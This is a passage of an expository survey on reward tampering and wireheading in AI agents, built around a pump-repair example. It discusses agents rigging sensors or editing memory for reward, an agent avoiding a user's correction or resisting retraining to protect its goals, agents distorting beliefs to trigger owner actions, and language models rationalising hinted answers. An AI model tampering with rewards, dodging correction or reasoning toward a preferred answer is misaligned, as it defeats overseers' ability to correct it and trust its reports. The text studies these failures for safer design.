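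His 2013 note describes the same choice in his own life. He says he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that he would then stop valuing his health and his wife. He judges this change in his motives by what he cares about now, though the addict he might become would presumably judge it differently.

In the 2012 paper, Hibbard also proves that an agent that can rewrite itself will never replace its utility function if it judges every rewrite by its present one. The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that the environment can't read or alter its program, and that the agent rewrites itself only for a strict improvement. The result applies to any utility function, so an agent with a bad one would keep it too.

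Hibbard argues that the agent can still improve its world model despite this result, but it has to compare models by how well they explain the past, as in his first step. It can't judge a new model by predicting the future, because all its predictions come from the old one. The designer should therefore have the agent update its model automatically, rather than let it accept or refuse each update according to the score it expects.

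### Dewey's observation-utility maximizers

Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), published a year before Hibbard's paper, also proposed that an agent compute its own utility. Its *observation-utility maximizer* assigns a utility U(h) to each complete history h of actions and observations and chooses the action with the highest expected U. The agent has this function from the start, so it doesn't need an outside signal to measure how well it has done. If it considers replacing U with a function that always returns 1, it judges the replacement by its current U and gains nothing from it.

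In the pump example, U could give 0 to every history in which the agent sets the gauge. An ordinary reward program that uses only the latest reading couldn't do this. Everitt and colleagues call such rewards history-based. They argue that if a fixed set of instructions reliably does the task, a history-based reward can always prevent tampering by stopping as soon as the agent departs from those instructions. They add that a designer who knew the instructions could program them directly, so the argument is little help in practice. A designer who wants U to reward success by any honest route must also anticipate the dishonest ones. Hibbard's model reduces this work by turning the history into a statement about the pump.

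Dewey also proposed agents that learn their utility function. Such a *value learner* has a pool of candidate functions and a rule, P(U|h), that gives the probability of each one after a history. It rates an action by

$$V(a) = \sum_h P(h|a)\sum_U P(U|h)\,U(h)$$

Here h is the whole history, including the part still to come. The agent therefore scores an action by the goals it expects to believe in later, which seems to be the mistake that led the pump agent to edit its memory. The LessWrong discussion *value learners and wireheading* addresses whether such an agent would tamper with its own values.

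The formula doesn't by itself reward editing a memory. The agent applies its present rule P(U|h) to a predicted history, and that history includes any tampering. If the rule gives no weight to a rigged signal, the agent gains nothing by rigging it. It gains only if the rule itself can be swayed, as with the drinks agent that adopts whatever answer it hears. The agent can therefore safely use its future beliefs in scoring if it works them out with its present rule from an accurate record, but not if it uses whatever number will be in its memory.

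### Tampering with the inputs to a reward function

Most reinforcement-learning agents receive their reward from an implemented reward function, usually a program that turns sensor data into a number. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can corrupt this reward. It can tamper with the function, for instance by editing the program, or it can tamper with the function's inputs, for instance by rigging the pump gauge, so that a correct program works from false information.

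In one example of input tampering, an agent on a grid should push diamonds into a goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. By visiting a particular square, the agent can add a fake diamond to its view, as if it had taped a picture to its camera lens. The fake stays in the same spot in its view wherever the agent goes. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

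The agent changes what its camera shows whenever it turns around, so a definition of tampering must exclude ordinary changes like this. Everitt and colleagues say that tampering occurs when the agent pushes the relation between the reward function's input and the features that matter for the task outside the range the designer intended. Putting a picture in front of the lens counts as tampering, even though the camera still correctly shows whatever is in front of it.

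An agent that shares its sensors with the reward function has some reason not to tamper with them, because it would lose information it needs. This reason disappears if the two have separate sensors. Giving the pump agent its own camera inside the casing, while the reward program still reads the gauge, therefore makes rigging the gauge more attractive.

### Belief-based rewards

With the belief-based rewards that Everitt and colleagues take from Hibbard, the reward function receives the agent's belief state in place of its raw observations. At each step, the agent plans as follows:

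1. Take the present predictive model, the present belief state and the present reward function.
2. For each possible policy, use the predictive model to simulate the belief states that would follow.
3. Score these belief states with the reward function and add up the scores.
4. Take the first action of the policy with the highest total.

The simulated beliefs are those that the agent's present model would produce. If the agent considers editing its memory, and the model correctly represents the edit, the simulated belief afterwards is 0.8 and the plan scores 0.8. If the agent considers inspecting the pump, the model simulates certainty after either result.

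This removes the gain from distorting a belief, but the reward may still favor not looking. Everitt and colleagues allow any function of the belief state, and the earlier calculations with comfort terms show how much the function's shape matters. They suggest paying the agent only when it's clear that the task is complete, which amounts to a threshold. Suppose the pump agent gets 1 if it finishes with a belief of at least some threshold and 0 otherwise, minus 0.3 for any repair:

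| Threshold | Leave the casing shut | Repair without looking | Inspect, and repair any fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.94 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.94 |

With the threshold at 0.95, an inspection is worth 0.24, more than the 0.14 it's worth to an ordinary condition agent. With the threshold at 0.75, the agent's belief is already high enough for full reward and inspecting could only lower that reward, so it leaves the casing shut without distorting anything. A reward equal to the probability that the pump is sound, like the confidence agent's, avoids the problem.

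### When the incentive to distort the model disappears

A belief-based reward raises a further difficulty if the predictive model can change. Everitt and colleagues give the example of two models that encode 90 percent confidence in state 1 differently, one as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that takes these numbers as input will encourage opposite behavior under the two models, although nothing in the world has changed. Further training could change the encoding as easily as tampering could.

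What the agent does about this depends on whether its plans take the change into account. Everitt and colleagues explain the difference with a reward function that a user may correct. The grid now contains a user and controls that set the reward for rocks and diamonds. The reward function wrongly favors rocks at first, but the agent receives a correction if it walks past the user:

| How the agent plans | What it does |
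|---|---|
| Maximizes whatever reward it will receive | sets the controls to reward both, then collects both |
| Uses its present reward function and expects later actions to follow the later one | avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present reward function and plans as if later actions will follow it too | lets the user correct it, then collects diamonds |

The second agent protects its reward function because a correction would make its later self work against its present goal. The third agent does not account for corrections when it plans, so it has no reason to seek or resist them.

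The same difference applies to predictive models. An agent that anticipates a change in its model may try to preserve the current one, or make sure that the reward function changes to match. For example, it might resist retraining that would make its beliefs about pumps more accurate. An agent that ignores future changes has no incentive to influence the model, provided that the reward function stays fixed and the model is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.

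An owner can easily break the second condition. Suppose the owner reads the agent's stored belief and repairs the pump for free whenever that belief falls below 0.5. The agent can then gain by corrupting its model so that it believes the pump is faulty. The owner makes the repair, the pump is certain to work, and the present model gives this plan a score of 1, compared with 0.94 for an honest inspection. Monitoring an agent's beliefs is sensible, but automatically acting on them gives the agent a reason to change them.

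Removing the incentive doesn't make the reward correct. Everitt and colleagues require that the reward function interpret the belief state accurately, since the agent could otherwise seek out beliefs that the function interprets wrongly. The belief state must also contain the relevant fact. Representing the real diamonds helps a model predict observations if the diamonds will sometimes come back into view. This can happen in the grid because the agent starts with a clear view and can remove the fakes. If a pump agent could rig its gauge permanently and would never open the casing again, a model trained only to predict the gauge could do so without representing the pump.

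These results come from causal diagrams and describe what an agent would gain by planning. They don't show that a trained system will plan this way. Even an agent with no incentive to distort its model may do so by accident, or because its training lets reward shape its beliefs. The second possibility is a reason to train the world model separately from the reward. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues named practical algorithms and experiments as the next step.

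### Finding the pump in a learned model

A designer who writes the world model by hand knows which variable represents the pump, but if the agent learns its model, nobody can tell in advance what variables it will contain. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* describes having to specify the utility function by hand as the main drawback of Hibbard's agents.

Hibbard separates three cases. If the designer knows the environment completely, as with chess, the utility function can refer directly to a model written in advance. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, a model-based utility function is impossible. If the designer knows the environment partly, as with the physical world, the designer writes a specification and relies on an algorithm to match it to some structure in the learned model. In Hibbard's example, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy. The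 specification might include his name, address and photographs, and the agent has to find both him and his health in its model.

Hibbard assumes that such matching algorithms exist and doesn't describe one. The match can fail because nothing in the model fits or because several things do. It can also change as the agent learns. An agent without a match may stop working or keep exploring to look for one.

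In Hibbard's second example, the agent's score depends on which variable the algorithm matches to the specification "the environment variable that is observed". Hibbard matches it to the hidden variable behind the sensor, which gives an honest agent 0.875. If the algorithm matched it to the sensor reading instead, the agent could set the reading to agree with its own prediction and score 1 every time. "The condition shown on the gauge" is just as ambiguous, and one interpretation turns a condition agent back into a gauge agent.

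### Carrying a goal over to a new model

A match can stop working when the agent adopts a better model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms, as in classical physics. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model.

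He proposes translating the new model back into the old one. Let U be the utility function on the states of the old model, and let φ assign each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average of U under that distribution. To find φ, a program also looks for a translation in the opposite direction and adjusts the pair until each model can be used to predict the other's transitions and sensor readings as closely as possible. It measures the remaining error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

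De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it's at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor actually has five positions. De Blanc ran the program ten times from random starting points, and it found several solutions. In the best one, the ends of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one, and the new middle position was split about evenly between the two old middle positions. The right-hand end kept a utility of 1 and every other position got 0, which is what most people would expect.

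The corridor is easy because the agent can see when it has reached the end. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it covers only models that have a finite number of states and share the same sensors and actions. He also says it takes too much computation for large models.

The pump example also illustrates a weakness that de Blanc doesn't discuss. Suppose the agent's first model has two states, sound and faulty, and a gauge that always shows which is true. The agent then learns that it can set the gauge, so its new model includes a state in which the pump is faulty but the gauge reads "sound". De Blanc's method favors translations that preserve sensor readings. If the gauge is the only sensor, the old state that best fits this reading is "sound", so the method would tend to give the faulty pump with a rigged gauge a utility of 1. Opening the casing would count against this translation,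 because the agent would expect to find something different inside a sound pump than inside a faulty one. The agent therefore needs a way to check the pump without the gauge, both before and after its model changes.

### Asking a model what it represents

Another approach is to train a second program, often called a reporter, to answer questions using the model's internal variables. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, posed the problem of making such a reporter answer truthfully and named it *eliciting latent knowledge*. Latent knowledge is what a model represents internally but doesn't show in its output.

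The designer could train the reporter on cases in which an engineer has judged the pump's condition. The reporter might learn to read the condition from the agent's model, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would conclude from the engineer's evidence. Both kinds of reporter answer every training question correctly as long as the engineer's judgments are right. Their answers differ when the agent has hidden a fault so well that the engineer would miss it, and the engineer can't supply correct answers for those cases.

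A utility function based on the second reporter would reward the agent for convincing the engineer. The difficulty resembles Cohen's magic box, where two accounts of reward fit all the data until something comes between the box and the camera. Here, however, the designer has to tell the two accounts apart, and may not be able to do so from the reporter's performance on checked cases.

### Rewards read from a trained latent state

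Trained world models already supply rewards from their internal states. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, studied one that learned from 872 episodes of people flying a simulated moon lander. The model's latent state has 272 numbers. Each new observation directly corrects 16 of them, while the other 256 carry memory forward and are affected by observations only through those 16. A part of the network called the reward head predicts the reward from all 272.

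Smolyanskiy and Shock measured what share of the reward head's sensitivity was to changes that could show up in the observations. They approximated the trained network with linear equations and found the directions in which a change to the latent state would alter at least one of the next 25 predicted observations. Late in training, these directions accounted for about 0.20 of the reward head's sensitivity in one run and 0.22 in another. When they retrained the model with a reward head that could read only the 16 corrected numbers, the share rose to about 0.28 in both cases.

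So most of the reward head's sensitivity, measured this way, was to features that the next 25 observations wouldn't directly reveal. For a pump agent, the equivalent would be a reward that depended partly on an internal number that no reading or inspection in that period could correct. The measurement is limited because rescaling the latent numbers changes the share without changing what the model does. Smolyanskiy and Shock checked for this in only one pair of runs, where the increase from the restricted reward head remained but shrank by about half. Observations may also correct a hidden feature indirectly, if the model has learned that it tends to occur with a visible one.

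They also found that the reward head was much less reliable on imagined states than on observed ones. A real crash carries a reward of −100. The reward head predicted about −80 when the model had observed the crash, but only −7 to −10 when the model imagined it 25 steps ahead. A planner that scores imagined futures would therefore treat a crash as a minor loss. This kind of error can make a plan score too well even if the agent never tampers with anything, and the model here wasn't distorting its beliefs to gain reward.

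In five of eight training runs, the planner's landings got worse late in training while the model's predictions on recorded data kept improving. Smolyanskiy and Shock claimed in earlier versions of the paper that their measure could predict this decline, but withdrew the claim after testing more runs. None of the 108 other statistics they calculated from the model and recorded data predicted it reliably either. Restricting the reward head didn't prevent the decline and may have made landings worse in one of the two pairs of runs. Smolyanskiy and Shock recommend letting the planner fly a small number of test episodes, since only those show what happens when it acts on its own model. For the pump, this would mean letting the agent run it for a while and then having someone else open the casing.

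## Keeping reward from shaping what the agent believes

The moon-lander model rated imagined crashes too favorably by accident. A model can also become too optimistic because something rewards it for favorable beliefs, and then better data may not correct the error. Economists have calculated how large this error should be in people who enjoy anticipating good outcomes. Much of their math also applies to a program trained for both accuracy and reward.

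### Why a small optimistic error can pay

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, assume that people get anticipatory utility, meaning that expecting good things makes them better off now. They then ask which beliefs would give a person the highest average well-being over T periods:

$$W = E\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{E}_t[U]\Big]$$

Here Ê is an expectation under the person's own beliefs, which affect how they feel in each period. E is an expectation under the true probabilities, which govern what happens to them.

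Brunnermeier and Parker model the choice of beliefs as automatic and unconscious. The person then applies Bayes' rule and acts sensibly on the resulting beliefs. People in the model also can't believe in impossible events, so they can be sure of winning a lottery only if they have a ticket.

The main result is that a little optimism nearly always makes the agent better off. A small error e raises anticipation in proportion to e, but the loss from acting on it grows with e², because a decision close to the best one is almost as good. Suppose the gain is 0.1e and the loss is e². The net gain, 0.1e − e², is largest at e = 0.05, where it is 0.0025, and falls to zero at e = 0.1. If the decision mattered ten times as much, making the loss 10e², the best error would shrink to 0.005 but not to zero.

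The pump agent chooses only between repairing and not repairing, so its losses come in jumps. Suppose it can't inspect the pump, and its beliefs maximize the average of what it expects and what it then gets. If it repairs the pump, it expects 0.7 and gets 0.7. If it is certain that the pump is sound, it leaves the pump alone and expects 1, whatever the true probability:

| True probability that the pump is sound | Average with an accurate belief | Average when certain the pump is sound | Loss to the owner from the better-scoring belief |
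|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.725 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0 |

At 0.8, false certainty doesn't harm the owner, because leaving the pump alone is the right decision anyway. Between 0.4 and 0.7, it stops the agent from making repairs the owner would want. Below 0.4, the agent does better with a belief that leads it to repair the pump.

*A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations* describes what happens without this counterweight. An agent has to close a gap b through effort, which carries a penalty. Luck may help or hinder it, but averages zero. With accurate beliefs, the best effort is b/2. An agent free to believe whatever it likes chooses to believe that luck will close the gap exactly, so it makes no effort and expects a perfect result.

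The errors can also point in opposite directions. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, identical investors can buy a risky asset or bet against it, and the asset has a 0.75 probability of doing well. In equilibrium, 78 percent of them put that probability at 0.82 and buy, while the other 22 percent put it at 0.38 and bet against it. Both groups enjoy looking forward to winning their bets. So a tester who averaged the errors of several copies of an agent could miss a large bias in each copy.

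### Spiegler's objections

The economist Ran Spiegler criticized this theory in 2008. *Optimistic versus Pessimistic* (Chen, 2013) summarizes two of his objections. One is that people with optimal expectations are never averse to information, so the theory can't explain why someone would turn down a free medical test or prefer a biased newspaper.

The pump agent shows why. With a true probability of 0.8 and a free inspection available, its best belief is just short of certainty. It then expects almost 1, still sees a tiny advantage in looking, and gets 0.94 when it looks. If the inspection costs 0.1, the agent will pay only if its belief is about 0.86 or lower, which gives it an average of 0.85. It averages 0.9 if it is certain and doesn't look. The most it will pay is about 0.058, although the inspection is worth 0.14 to the owner. Unlike the agent with a √p comfort term, this agent doesn't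 expect to lose comfort by looking, but it undervalues inspections because it is too sure of the answer.

Spiegler's other objection is that an option the agent never takes can change its choice between the remaining ones. Suppose the true probability of a sound pump is 0.45, so the agent is certain that the pump is sound and leaves it alone. The designer then adds a button that runs the pump at double speed, which is worth 1.2 if the pump is sound and −1.8 if it is faulty. An agent certain of a sound pump would press the button and get −0.45 on average. To keep from pressing it, the agent would have to put the probability of a sound pump no higher than 0.9, and leaving the pump alone would then average only 0.675. Repairing the pump averages 0.7, so the agent now repairs it and never presses the button.

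Economists count this against the theory because a consistent chooser shouldn't behave this way. It is a practical problem for designers because, if an agent's beliefs adapt to its rewards, testing it with one set of available actions may not predict how it will treat the same pump when it has a different set.

### Misreading a threatening pattern

The theory predicts that people will be more accurate when mistakes have worse consequences. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) tested this with five experiments and 1,714 participants.

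In the first experiment, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it leaned left or right. Before each trial, they learned which direction carried a threat. If the pattern leaned that way, they had a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds. Their answer had no effect on the shock, so they could earn the most by reporting the pattern correctly. The threatening direction changed between trials, so a habit of answering "left" couldn't produce the result.

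People identified 72.3 percent of the safe patterns correctly and 68.6 percent of the threatening ones. Three further experiments replaced the shock with a possible loss of money and varied the task:

| Task and threat | Participants | Drop in accuracy on threatening patterns, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One striped pattern, electric shock | 60 | 4.1 |
| One striped pattern, loss of money | 221 | 16.5 |
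| Eight striped patterns in a row, loss of money | 426 | 4.3 |
| Red and blue dots to compare, loss of money | 407 | 8.5 |

Engelmann and colleagues compare the results with a formula for the expected size of the bias, measured as the difference in belief between safe and threatening patterns:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{2\sigma q Z}{M + 2\lambda}$$

The top of the fraction contains the weight of anxiety σ, the chance q of the bad outcome after a threatening pattern, and its severity Z. The bottom contains the prize M for accuracy and the mental effort λ needed to believe something against the evidence. Clear evidence makes λ large, so the formula predicts less bias when the pattern is easy to see.

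That prediction held in all four experiments. With the shocks, the gap was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 points for the hardest. The prediction about pay mostly failed. Raising the prize from €1 to €20 made no significant difference in the laboratory, and raising it from £0.05 to £10 didn't reduce the bias with eight patterns in a row. People took longer and reported concentrating harder, but they didn't become more accurate. Higher pay reduced the bias only in the dot task, where participants had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots, and only in people who put in more effort and became more accurate. Pay seems to have worked by getting people to collect better evidence, which limits what they can persuade themselves to believe.

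Larger losses didn't significantly increase the bias either, though people said they felt more anxious about them. In the fifth experiment, with 600 participants, the bias appeared when Engelmann and colleagues described the money as a loss, but people were somewhat pessimistic when they described it as a gain.

The shock experiment also measured belief directly, by asking people how confident they were and rewarding honest answers. On average, they put the chance that they had seen a threatening pattern at 48.57 percent, when it was really 50 percent. The difference is small, but an exact Bayesian who knew the true rate would average 50 percent. This is evidence that people updated their beliefs in a biased way, and not only that they were biased in what they chose to look at.

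### Good news and bad news about oneself

People also seem to resist bad news about themselves. In *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, Eil and Rao (2011) gave people objective feedback about their intelligence and looks. People updated their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires after good news, but after bad news they took too little account of the strength of the evidence, updated much less predictably, and tended to avoid further information. This pattern did not appear in a control condition where people had no stake in the topic.

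Later experiments have produced conflicting evidence about how general the effect is. In *Belief updating*, Barron (2021) tested whether it extends to states that differ only in how much money people receive, and found no asymmetry. Results from studies of flattering and unflattering feedback are also mixed. The economist Kozakiewicz suggests that some studies lacked a proper control condition or ignored when participants would learn the truth. In her own experiment, she found a strong asymmetry in how people updated after good news.

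Part of the disagreement may come from how people received the news. In *Protecting the Ego*, Castagnetti and Schmacker (2021) used a red sign to tell some people they were in the bottom half. Others got a gray sign containing only three dots, which meant the same thing in context. A Bayesian would treat the signs alike, but people updated less on bad news from the gray one. The difference disappeared when the information didn't reflect on them. This fits the shock experiments, where the bias was also largest when the evidence was easiest to misread.

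Together, these studies make it likely that people's beliefs shift toward what they want to be true under some conditions, especially when the evidence is ambiguous and there is a threat. They don't support the claim that people always give good news more weight.

### When not knowing is useful

Some people would object that a comfortable error isn't always a defect. In *Homo Ignorans* (2016), the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel argue that choosing not to know something can spare people distress or regret, preserve suspense, or keep a judgment fair, as when an orchestra holds auditions behind a screen. Brunnermeier and Parker add that happiness is linked to better health, and that many economic settings favor people who take more risk.

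Most benefits of comfortable beliefs depend on someone experiencing them. A patient who chooses not to find out about an untreatable disease may have better years as a result. Rewarding a faulty pump's controller for comfortable beliefs does not fix the pump, and it benefits nobody unless there is some reason to think the controller has experiences.

The argument about fairness does apply to artificial agents. A designer may have good reason to hide an applicant's name from a program that ranks job applications, but the program can still interpret everything else accurately. People often can't separate the two so neatly, since they can't unlearn a name or decide to feel calm without also deciding that things are fine.

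### Treating success as evidence

A machine with no comfort term can still make the same errors because of how it plans. One popular approach treats planning as inference. The designer adds a variable that represents success, tells the model that success has occurred, and asks which actions probably led to it. Sergey Levine's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explains this approach and how it can lead to these errors.

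Suppose the pump agent has found a fault. It can repair the pump, which scores 0.7, or restart it, which costs nothing and clears the fault one time in ten. If "success" means that the pump ends up working, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{works}\,|\,\text{restart},\,\text{success}) = \frac{0.1\times 1}{0.1\times 1 + 0.9\times 0} = 1$$

The calculation is correct, because every restart that succeeded did clear the fault. But a planner that uses this probability to predict what a restart will do calculates an expected score of 1 and chooses to restart, although its average score is 0.1.

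Levine's version makes success a matter of degree. Each outcome with reward r gets a weight proportional to exp(r/τ), and a smaller τ means a stricter standard. The score of an action is then

$$\tau \log \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,e^{r(s')/\tau}$$

For the restart, this gives:

| τ | Chance of a working pump, given success | Score of restarting | Score of repairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.7 |
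| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.77 | 0.7 |

With τ at 0.1, the agent prefers the restart. If both actions start out equally likely, under this method the agent chooses each with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), so it restarts the pump about two times in three.

The repair is to let knowledge of success change the agent's choice of action but not its predictions about the pump. The agent controls its own actions, so it makes sense to ask which ones go with success. It doesn't control whether a restart clears the fault. Levine holds the dynamics P(s′|s,a) fixed and looks for the policy π that comes closest to the successful trajectories under that restriction. The terms for the dynamics then cancel, and the agent maximizes

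$$E_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \tau H(\pi)$$

where H(π), the entropy of the policy along the way, rewards some randomness in its choices. The restart now scores 0.1 for every τ. With τ at 0.1, the agent chooses it about once in 400 faults.

Policies that learn from recordings can reintroduce the error. A return-conditioned policy learns to predict which action someone took, given the situation and the total reward that followed. To get good behavior, the user asks it for a high total. Suppose the recordings contain 100 restarts and 100 repairs of faulty pumps. Ten restarts ended with a total of 1 and the other 90 with 0, while all the repairs ended with 0.7. Every recording with a total of 1 contains a restart, so a policy asked for 1 will restart the pump.

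Paster, McIlraith and Ba address this problem in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) by grouping recordings according to what the agent could control and labeling each one with its group's average total. The restarts all get the label 0.1, including the lucky ones, and the highest total anyone can ask for is the 0.7 from a repair. This method depends on distinguishing luck from skill correctly. If an experienced operator restarted only those pumps likely to recover, a program without access to the operator's reasons would misclassify good judgment as luck.

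### Preferences written as expectations

The same worry applies to active inference because goals are represented as probabilities, such as a distribution in which the pump almost always works. Critics can reasonably ask why an active inference agent wouldn't just believe that its preferred state already holds. This objection is separate from the dark-room problem, the concern that an agent built to avoid surprise would hide from anything new.

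An agent's preferences would distort its beliefs if the designer used the same distribution for both. Suppose the agent's preference distribution gives a sound pump a probability of 0.99, the true prior is 0.8, and the gauge is right 90 percent of the time. After a "faulty" reading, an agent with the true prior puts the probability of a sound pump at 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. An agent that uses its preference as its prior puts it at 0.099/0.108, or about 0.92, and leaves the pump alone.

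The defense is to keep the two kinds of expectation apart. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, describe an agent by a prediction model, which gives the probable results of its actions, and a preference model, which gives the results it is built to bring about. For each possible plan, the agent first uses the prediction model to infer what would happen. It then scores the plan by its expected free energy, for which a lower value is better:

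$$D_{KL}\big[\,P(s\,|\,\text{plan})\;\|\;P_{\text{pref}}(s)\,\big] + E\big[H[P(o|s)]\big]$$

The left term, called risk, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predicted states from the preferred ones. The right term, called ambiguity, is large when the plan leads to states whose observations are hard to predict. After the "faulty" reading, leaving the pump alone has a risk of about 2.57, and repairing it has a risk of about 0.01. The ambiguity is the same for both because the gauge is equally reliable in either state. The agent therefore repairs the pump. Its preference changes its action but not its belief, which stays at 0.31 until the repair.

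Da Costa and colleagues add that the two models must agree on whatever they share, such as how states produce observations. Otherwise, in a preference model, "faulty" could be a normal reading for a sound pump.

This answers the objection for an agent that follows the recipe. But Da Costa and colleagues also show that, under their assumptions, any reinforcement-learning agent behaves like an active-inference agent with some pair of models. Calling an agent an active-inference agent therefore doesn't guarantee that its preferences stay out of its beliefs. A designer has to check that the preferred probabilities never enter the step where the agent works out what is true. This is harder to check if one neural network approximates both models.

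### Training the world model and the policy

Many agents learn a world model and a policy, the rule for choosing actions, at the same time. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta and Lee, 2026) uses DreamerV3, one of the best-known designs of this kind. Its world model learns from stored experience to predict what happens next, including the reward. The policy then trains on trajectories that the world model generates.

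Reward appears in this design as something to predict. The model loses accuracy if it forecasts too much reward, just as it does if it forecasts too little. The danger comes from training the model to make imagined reward large. Suppose a designer trains the pump's world model on its squared prediction error, but lets a tenth of the imagined reward count in its favor. For an agent that leaves the pump alone, the imagined reward is the forecast probability p̂ that the pump is sound. Apart from a constant, training minimizes

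$$(\hat{p}-p)^2 - 0.1\,\hat{p}$$

and the best forecast is p + 0.05. This is Brunnermeier and Parker's trade-off again, with the same numbers. The model will claim 0.85 when the truth is 0.8. At a true probability of 0.66 it will claim 0.71, and the agent will leave alone a pump that it should repair.

A designer could create this mixture accidentally, for instance by letting the policy's training signal update the network that holds the world model. More data doesn't help if accuracy and reward keep the same relative weight. If each new reading adds to the weight of accuracy while the weight of reward stays fixed, the error shrinks, but it remains largest where readings are rare. Engelmann and colleagues found the same pattern in people, who were most biased when the evidence was weakest.

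Brunnermeier and Parker point out that accurate beliefs become optimal if the objective used to choose beliefs leaves out anticipation and counts only what actually happens. For the world model, that means removing the −0.1p̂ term.

Even with separate training, the agent will be too optimistic about the plans it chooses, because the planner still picks the plan that looks best. Suppose two plans are each worth 0.5, and the model independently overrates or underrates each by 0.2 with equal probability. At least one plan will look like 0.7 three times in four, so the chosen plan will look like 0.6 on average. The agent therefore overestimates its chosen plan by an average of 0.1, even though the model's estimates are unbiased.

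Gupta and Lee try to limit the damage by deciding how far to trust each imagined trajectory. Beyond that point, the agent relies on a separate estimate of long-run value. They say this moves the risk of error from the world model to the value estimate but doesn't remove it. They also don't assume that their signal for where to stop identifies inaccurate predictions. MOPO, an older method they describe, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward when the model is uncertain. Both methods make the planner more cautious without changing the model's probabilities. Caution belongs in the planner because a pessimistic world model would be as wrong about pumps as an optimistic one.

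### When prediction really tests a belief

Training for accuracy protects a belief only if the predictions depend on it. In *Textual Belief States for World Models*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) study language models that write down their belief as text, such as a list of which doors are open, and then predict the next observation. In many such systems, the part that predicts can also read the full history, so it doesn't need the written belief. Gao and colleagues prove that the belief can then be the same text in every situation without any loss of accuracy.

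For the pump, this means a program could keep the note "pump sound" forever and still predict the gauge from the last hundred readings. If another part of the system rewarded cheerful notes, nothing would counteract that reward.

Their remedy is to have the model read the history, write a belief, and then predict the next state from only that belief and the chosen action. It then predicts the next observation from the new state. If two histories require different predictions but produce the same belief, the model must get at least one wrong. Perfect prediction therefore guarantees that the belief contains all the information in the history about the next observation.

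Gao and colleagues train the beliefs by reinforcement learning because the beliefs are written text, which doesn't allow the usual gradient methods. The model writes several candidate beliefs for one history, several next states for each belief, and several predicted observations for each next state. Each prediction gets a score for how well it matches the facts in the real observation, and each belief gets the average score of the predictions that followed from it. In two text-based game environments, this improved the quality of the beliefs by up to 57 percent and maintained the accuracy of one-step predictions.

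Reward does shape belief in this system, but mainly by favoring accuracy. Smaller rewards favor beliefs that are compact and free of repetition, and none of the rewards depends on whether the news is good. The guarantee covers only the next observation, so a hairline crack that won't affect any reading for a month could disappear from the notes. Gao and colleagues note that a belief becomes sufficient for later observations too if the model also accurately predicts how states change.

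### Reasoning toward an answer already chosen

Language models often write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. If training rewards only the answer, nothing checks the reasoning directly. Suppose a maintenance program writes its reasoning, judges whether a pump is sound or faulty, and scores 1 if the owner accepts the verdict. If owners accept "sound" more readily than "faulty", training will strengthen whatever text tends to lead to "sound", including passages that attribute a cracked bearing to ordinary wear. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) studies this kind of motivated reasoning, which arises when reinforcement learning rewards a model's behavior.

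Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for motivated reasoning inside three small open models. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with a hint that favored one answer. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag that marked one choice as correct. They called a response motivated if the model gave the hinted answer only with the hint, aligned if it gave the hinted answer both times, and resistant if it gave the same other answer both times.

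The earlier answer attributed to the model had the strongest influence, and the tag had the weakest. Hints changed more answers to common-sense questions than to algebra problems, which Mirtaheri and Belkin attribute to the looser constraints of common-sense questions. This again resembles how ambiguous patterns gave people more room for wishful thinking.

They then kept only the responses whose reasoning didn't mention the hint, and trained probes on them. A probe is a small program that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it works, and estimates some fact from them. They trained one probe to identify which answer the hint had favored. For one model on one set of questions, it was right 99 percent of the time at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell close to the 25 percent expected from guessing in the middle, then rose to 95 percent near the end, just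 before the model answered.

Other probes predicted motivated responses before the model had written anything, with an AUC between 65 and 82 percent across models, question sets and types of hint. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random motivated case higher than a random non-motivated one, so guessing would give 50 percent. After the reasoning was complete, probes distinguished motivated from aligned responses better than a separate language model that read the whole text.

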